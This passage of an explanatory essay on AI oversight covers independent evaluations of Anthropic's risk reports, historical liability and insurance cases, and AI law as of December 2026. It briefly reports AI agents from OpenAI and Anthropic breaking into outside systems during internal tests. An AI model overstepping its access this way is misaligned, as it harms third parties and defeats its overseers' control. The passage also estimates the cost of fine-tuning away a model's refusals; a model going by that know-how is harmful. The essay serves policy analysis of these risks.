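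Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made the models trustworthy. That reassurance weakens as models become more capable. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The reviewers could not confirm that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Jurkovic and colleagues had only the company's own document, so they could find faults in its reasoning but could not check its measurements.

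Access improved while that review was on its way to publication. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) says the team has six members, with company hardware and a place to work. According to its headline, Anthropic has no veto over publication of the risk analysis.

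Two assessments followed on 5 November. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

The public and private versions of the risk report differed on this point. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. A gap of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in such an estimate, so the company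 had considerable freedom to choose which side of the line to report. Gujarat's auditors also favoured readings just below the limit. However, one figure can't show that Anthropic habitually reports this way, and the company did share its doubts with METR.

Outsiders still can't check most of what METR saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The reason is believable, and publishing one company's methods for faster progress could make the race worse. But competition then limits verification as well as safety, because a company may have to give away an advantage to prove its restraint in public. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and say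 where the cuts mattered, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small and Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to decline the audit.

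METR has been more candid than this suggests. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, and Anthropic invited the evaluators back with more access. A garage that failed its customers' cars so often would expect to lose their business. Gyges has the stronger case on authority, since METR can criticise a model but can't stop its release, and Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement.

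AI companies could copy parts of the Gujarat reform. Assigning evaluators at random would achieve little while so few teams have the necessary skills, but one team can apply the same test to competing companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could pay evaluators from a common fund, so that no single developer could cut off a critic's income. Anthropic already works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and a second team with the same access as METR could re-examine a random sample of METR's findings, including those the public can't see.

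## Liability, insurance and legal mandates: what changed when the law did

Liability can make a company careful even without inspections, if the company expects to pay for the harm it causes. That pressure weakens once the cost of the harm exceeds the company's assets.

Victims also have to show who hurt them, which is hard when the harm comes from the exhaust of many trucks, or from a cyberattack that a modified AI model may have helped to write. Some victims cannot sue at all, and liability sometimes comes too late to matter. Econlib gives the example of asbestos, where firms became liable decades after the exposure, under legal doctrines that none of them could have anticipated.

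Insurance replaces the risk of a rare, very large loss with a yearly premium. If careful customers pay a lower premium, they benefit from caution long before any accident. Insurance that charges everyone the same removes much of the reason to be careful.

### Workers' compensation in factories and coal mines

Around 1900, an injured American worker could sue but seldom won. The worker had to prove the employer's negligence, and the usual witnesses were fellow workers reluctant to testify against the employer, according to *Historical Development of Workmens Compensation* (2021). Even if the worker proved negligence, the employer could avoid liability by showing that the worker had been careless, that a colleague had caused the accident, or that the danger was a normal part of the job.

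From 1911 most states replaced these lawsuits with workers' compensation. Employers now paid a set amount for almost any work injury, whoever was at fault, and workers gave up the right to sue. Before the change, families of workers killed on the job received an average of about 0.6 to 1.1 years' income, counting those who got nothing. Afterward nearly all families received something, and the average was two to four years' income. A death now cost the employer roughly three times as much, although lower wages offset part of the increase.

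States changed their laws in different years, which lets economists compare them. James Chelius's *Liability for Industrial Accidents* (1976) found that deaths from machinery between 1900 and 1940 fell, relative to the national rate, in states that had adopted compensation. Price Fishback's *Liability Rules and Accident Prevention in the Workplace* (1987) made a similar comparison for coal mines in the early twentieth century and found that fatal accidents rose.

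Fishback's explanation depends on who could prevent the accident. In a factory, the employer decides whether a press has a guard, and a foreman can see whether people use it. Coal miners of that period worked in small groups in separate underground rooms, where a foreman might look in once a day. Roof falls were the main cause of death. Miners decided when to stop and set timber props, and because the company paid them by the ton, they lost money whenever they did. Compensation made an accident less ruinous for a miner's family, so miners had somewhat less reason to stop. Owners, meanwhile, found it cheaper to pay claims than to supervise hundreds of rooms.

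This reconciles the two results well, though neither study observed how carefully anyone worked. It also suggests that raising an employer's liability helps most where the employer controls the precaution. Making employers pay more for injuries would probably do more to get a German lathe owner to buy a machine with a safe set-up mode than to stop an operator from taping a switch.

Employers also shaped early safety legislation. In a separate study, Fishback found that large coal companies limited its scope, weakened its enforcement, and pressed for rules that inspectors would apply to miners more than to managers.

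Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi studied the mature system in *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation* (1989). Using a new federal count of deaths at work, they estimated that the rate of fatal accidents would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation. The likely reason is that large employers pay higher insurance premiums if they have many accidents. But every state had a programme by then, so the estimate comes from comparing generous benefits with low ones and extrapolating to no benefits at all. States with generous benefits may also differ in other ways that affect safety.

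### One coupler for every railroad

American brakemen used to join freight cars by standing between them, guiding an iron link into a socket and dropping a pin through it as the cars met. In 1889, the first year with national statistics, this work killed about 300 railroad employees and injured about 6,800, a third of all the injuries that year.

Automatic couplers, which lock when the cars touch, already existed. But freight cars travelled on other companies' lines, so a railroad that bought the new couplers would often have its cars connected to cars with old ones, and a mixed pair could be more dangerous to connect than two old couplers. Each company gained little from buying the new couplers until the others bought them too. By 1893 about a quarter of the equipment had automatic couplers.

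In 1893 Congress passed the first Safety Appliance Act. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones in Railroad Safety*, the act required automatic couplers on cars in interstate traffic, and enough power-braked cars in each train for the engineer to control its speed without hand brakes. A railroad could refuse another company's cars if they lacked the required brakes. If a car that violated the act injured a worker, the railroad could no longer argue that the worker had accepted the risk. Regulators extended the deadline from 1898 to 1900.

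| Coupling accidents per 1,000 trainmen | 1893 | 1908 |
|---|---|---|
| Injured | 77 | 16 |
| Killed | 3 | 1 |

Injuries fell by 79%. Couplers had been spreading before 1893, so some of this decline would have happened anyway, and there was no group of railroads outside the law to compare against. But trainmen's risk from other kinds of accident did not fall comparably, so a general improvement in railroad safety is an unlikely explanation.

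The couplers suited a mandate because every competing railroad had to buy them at about the same time, so complying put none at a disadvantage. The law also created the uniform network that made the equipment useful. Better brakes and couplings let railroads run longer trains, and much of the supposed performance loss was therefore a one-time expense.

### SawStop and the evidence a safer product creates

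In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, built a table saw that could distinguish skin from wood. The blade carries a small electrical signal, which changes when a person touches it. A spring then drives an aluminium block into the teeth, which stops the blade within about five thousandths of a second. Each activation ruins the block and often the blade, so false alarms are expensive.

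Gass and his partners wanted to license the brake to established manufacturers. Ryobi negotiated an agreement in 2002 but never signed it, and no other large maker took a licence. The partners' company, SawStop, began selling its own saw in 2004.

In 2014 SawStop sued a group of manufacturers, alleging that they had agreed at a trade association meeting in October 2001 not to adopt its saw brake. The alleged motive was to limit liability. A person who sues over a dangerous design usually has to show that a safer one was practical, and a competitor's saw already on sale is strong evidence of that. If one company adopted the brake, lawyers could cite its saws in suits against the others, which could no longer say that no manufacturer considered the brake ready.

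A federal district court dismissed the case, but in 2015 an appeals court revived the boycott claim by two votes to one, holding that SawStop had alleged enough facts to proceed. SawStop eventually lost because it had sued too late, so no court ever decided whether the manufacturers had agreed to a boycott. A simpler possibility is that each company separately disliked the royalty, the added price and the risk of false alarms.

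Juries heard the argument about safer designs. Carlos Osorio, a flooring installer near Boston, badly injured his hand in 2005 on a Ryobi saw that had cost less than $200. In 2010 a jury awarded him $1.5 million, although it put 35% of the fault on him, and an appeals court upheld the award the next year. Other plaintiffs lost. In an Illinois case a jury sided with Ryobi, but an appeals court ordered a new trial because Ryobi's lawyer had improperly suggested that the lawsuit was a scheme to help Gass.

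Occasional verdicts of this size put little pressure on a large manufacturer. Suppose the brake adds $100 to the cost of a saw (an invented figure) and a company sells 100,000 saws a year. Fitting it to every saw would cost $10 million a year, as much as six or seven Osorio verdicts. The National Consumers League puts blade injuries at 54,850 a year, including 4,000 amputations, according to Woodworking Network. If most victims sued and won, there would be far more than seven claims a year, so evidently most do not. The companies could therefore absorb the lawsuits they faced, while taking a licence might have invited more.

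A federal mandate would have ended this calculation, as it did for the railroads, by making every company fit the brake at the same time. With table saws, however, one company held the patents. The SBA Office of Advocacy complained in *Advocacy Comments on CPSC’s Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024) that the safety commission had still not set out what licences would cost small manufacturers. In February 2024 SawStop's owner offered to give up an important patent once a rule took effect, which answered part of the objection, but it held many other patents.

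CPSC now lists its withdrawal of the rule among its achievements. The notice in the Federal Register ended a proceeding that began in October 2011, and any future attempt would have to start with a new proposed rule. As of December 2026, 27 years after Gass built the brake, no federal rule requires it.

### Nuclear operators that pay for each other's accidents

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 destroyed one company's reactor and made the public afraid of nuclear reactors in general. Later that year, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other plants, inspect each site about every two years and grade it from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Chief executives learn one another's grades at a private annual meeting.

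A good grade lowers an operator's insurance premium. The operators jointly own the insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures only INPO members. It covers damage to plants and the cost of buying replacement power during a long outage. Few commercial insurers know as much about how a customer runs its plant from day to day.

Federal law ties the companies together for harm to the public as well. Each site carries $500 million of ordinary liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With roughly 95 reactors, that adds

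95 × $166 million ≈ $15.8 billion

A careless operator can therefore cost a careful one a lot of money. Joseph Rees named his 1994 history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, after this shared predicament. The pool also partly addresses the problem of harm that exceeds a firm's assets, but it is limited to about $16 billion, and a catastrophe near a large city could cost many times that.

INPO's peer pressure had an effect at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, but only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in March 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO told the owner's board bluntly that the company's management was to blame, and senior executives left in 1988.

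Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably contributed, but every operator joined and the regulator grew stricter over the same years, so nobody can separate the two effects. Most utilities in the early years also had regional monopolies, so they could share their methods without losing customers. AI developers would find sharing harder, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's published evidence show.

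### Why armed forces and their suppliers seldom pay

A government is immune from lawsuits unless it consents to them. The United States consented to many accident claims in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, but kept its immunity for wartime combat, claims arising in foreign countries and decisions that involve policy judgement. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court added that members of the armed forces cannot sue the government for injuries connected with their service. If the Jutland magazine fires had happened on American ships, the families would have had no claim.

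Suppliers have a separate defence. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned off Virginia in 1983 after a crash he had survived. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water, and won $725,000 from the manufacturer. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if

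- the government approved reasonably precise specifications,
- the equipment conformed to them, and
- the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

The court reasoned that choosing military equipment means trading safety against combat performance, and that juries should not second-guess those choices in lawsuits against suppliers. Suppliers would also have passed the cost of those lawsuits on to the government through higher prices. The third condition gives suppliers a reason to report dangers. But a supplier that reports a danger and then builds to the specification is not liable, even if the specification leaves out a cheap safeguard.

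Foreign victims have no more success in court. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Families sued the United States and the makers of the ship's Aegis air-defence system. An appeals court rejected both claims in 1992 because the killing had happened in combat. The United States later paid $61.8 million to the victims' families in a settlement with Iran, but the companies paid nothing.

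Liability therefore does little to make a military supplier keep a safety constraint, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that a supplier can lose heavily by insisting on one. An AI company might still be more exposed to liability than an aircraft manufacturer, because it sells roughly the same model to everybody and may struggle to show that the government approved precise specifications for the model. No court has yet had to decide whether the government did so for an AI model used in a weapon.

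### What applies to AI in December 2026

| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for developers of general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, most duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| EU product liability directive | Adopted, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
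| EU AI liability directive | Withdrawn in 2025, with some members of parliament asking for a new one |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| US federal liability law specific to AI | None |

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) will make it easier for ordinary people in Europe to win compensation. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not negligence. The directive applies from 9 December, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law.

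Several of the directive's provisions deal with the difficulty of tracing harm. A court can order a developer to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. If a developer cannot pay, the directive allows governments to set up compensation schemes but does not require them to.

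It also provides that a product is not defective solely because a better one is on sale. This would have been relevant to the table-saw manufacturers, because under that rule companies have less to fear from a rival's improvement, and a group of them would have less reason to suppress it. However, the rule also makes it cheaper to keep selling the worse product.

The directive compensates only natural persons, for death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data. A company gets nothing under it when an AI agent breaks into its systems, as OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face in July while undergoing internal tests. Partly because of such incidents, the withdrawn AI liability directive has regained supporters. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes the debate over who should answer for harm before commercial deployment. In October, Socialist and Green members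 of the European Parliament called for a new liability act, and one of them wanted it to cover testing and development. The centre-right answered that the AI Act is enough. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Sam Altman has suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

The AI Act is enforced through regulators and fines, and does not compensate victims. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) explains that since August the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with €20 billion in turnover is €600 million, which is enough to matter if a breach is likely to be discovered. The Commission's AI Office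 sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

It is also looking into the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents got into outside systems, though lawyers dispute whether the act covers them (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Formal proceedings could begin in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Faisal (2026), *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*. Meanwhile, an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed most duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, policing and medical devices. Many of the technical standards those duties depend on are still unfinished (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

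California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest, with over $500 million in yearly revenue, must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion. The law creates no right to sue for people harmed by a model. SB 53 makes a published promise enforceable, but a developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons, so the law could not have held Anthropic to its old promise to pause.

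### Who answers for a modified model

Under the EU's AI Act, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances. Even then, the duties cover only the modification, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

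Removing a model's refusals comes nowhere near the threshold. At $2.40 an hour for a rented chip, $1,200 buys 500 hours. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that is

500 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 7 × 10²⁰ operations

A third of a training run of 10²⁵ operations is more than 4,000 times as much. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes the one-third threshold as a rule of thumb for the actual test, which is whether the alteration significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The AI Office could argue that removing refusals changes the risk, but by the rule of thumb the alteration is too small to count.

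The product liability directive bases responsibility for modified products on danger rather than computing power. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes liable as its manufacturer. Where product-safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. A start-up that removes a model's refusals and sells access to it could well meet this definition. It would not be liable if it proved that the harm came from a part of the model its modification had not affected.

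A hobbyist who posts the same model free of charge would usually be exempt, because the directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that then builds the model into its product is liable. The original developer can often defend itself by showing that the defect arose later, but this defence fails if the defect came from a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control, which includes changes the manufacturer "authorises or consents to". Courts may have to decide whether an open licence that permits any alteration counts as consent. If the developer's risk assessment predicted that people would remove the model's refusals, it may also be harder to argue that the removal was a substantial modification.

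### Insurers and the suits over racing and slowing down

Insurers have been reducing their coverage of AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already written broader exclusions for other business policies. A company whose policy has such a clause pays for its own AI accidents, which gives it more reason to be careful as long as it can afford them. But it loses the inspections and premium discounts an insurer could offer.

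Specialist AI policies cannot cover the largest risks. Anthropic told investors in November that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could underwrite, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). A promise of compensation after such an incident is worth little.

Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, filed the complaint containing that statement in a San Francisco court on 12 November. Instead of compensation, they asked for an order stopping Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. They rely on California's unfair competition law and allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems. The law lets private parties sue only if they have lost money or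 property, so the groups need a loss of their own. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they say they had to divert resources from other work.

An order to stop would avoid the problem of harm that nobody could pay for, because it would act beforehand. It would also cover five competitors at once, so none would fall behind the other four, though developers elsewhere could continue. But the court has not yet ruled, and a judge would have to decide from forecasts. Much of the complaint consists of the companies' own warnings about their technology, and if those warnings help win the case, company lawyers will advise saying less in future. Liability similarly discouraged candour about safer saws, if SawStop's account is right.

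OpenAI faces other suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight filed by state attorneys general in October. Many of their claims resemble earlier ones against Meta over teenagers' use of social media. These claims concern harm to existing users, which courts know how to weigh.

Slowing down also carries legal risks. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that in September lawyers for a group of paying subscribers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of violating antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. Competition law is meant to stop rivals from jointly withholding a better product, and a safety purpose does not automatically excuse them. A statute requiring developers to pace their work would largely remove this risk. Under voluntary agreements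 such as the White House accord, however, each developer has to judge how much restraint it can safely discuss with the others.
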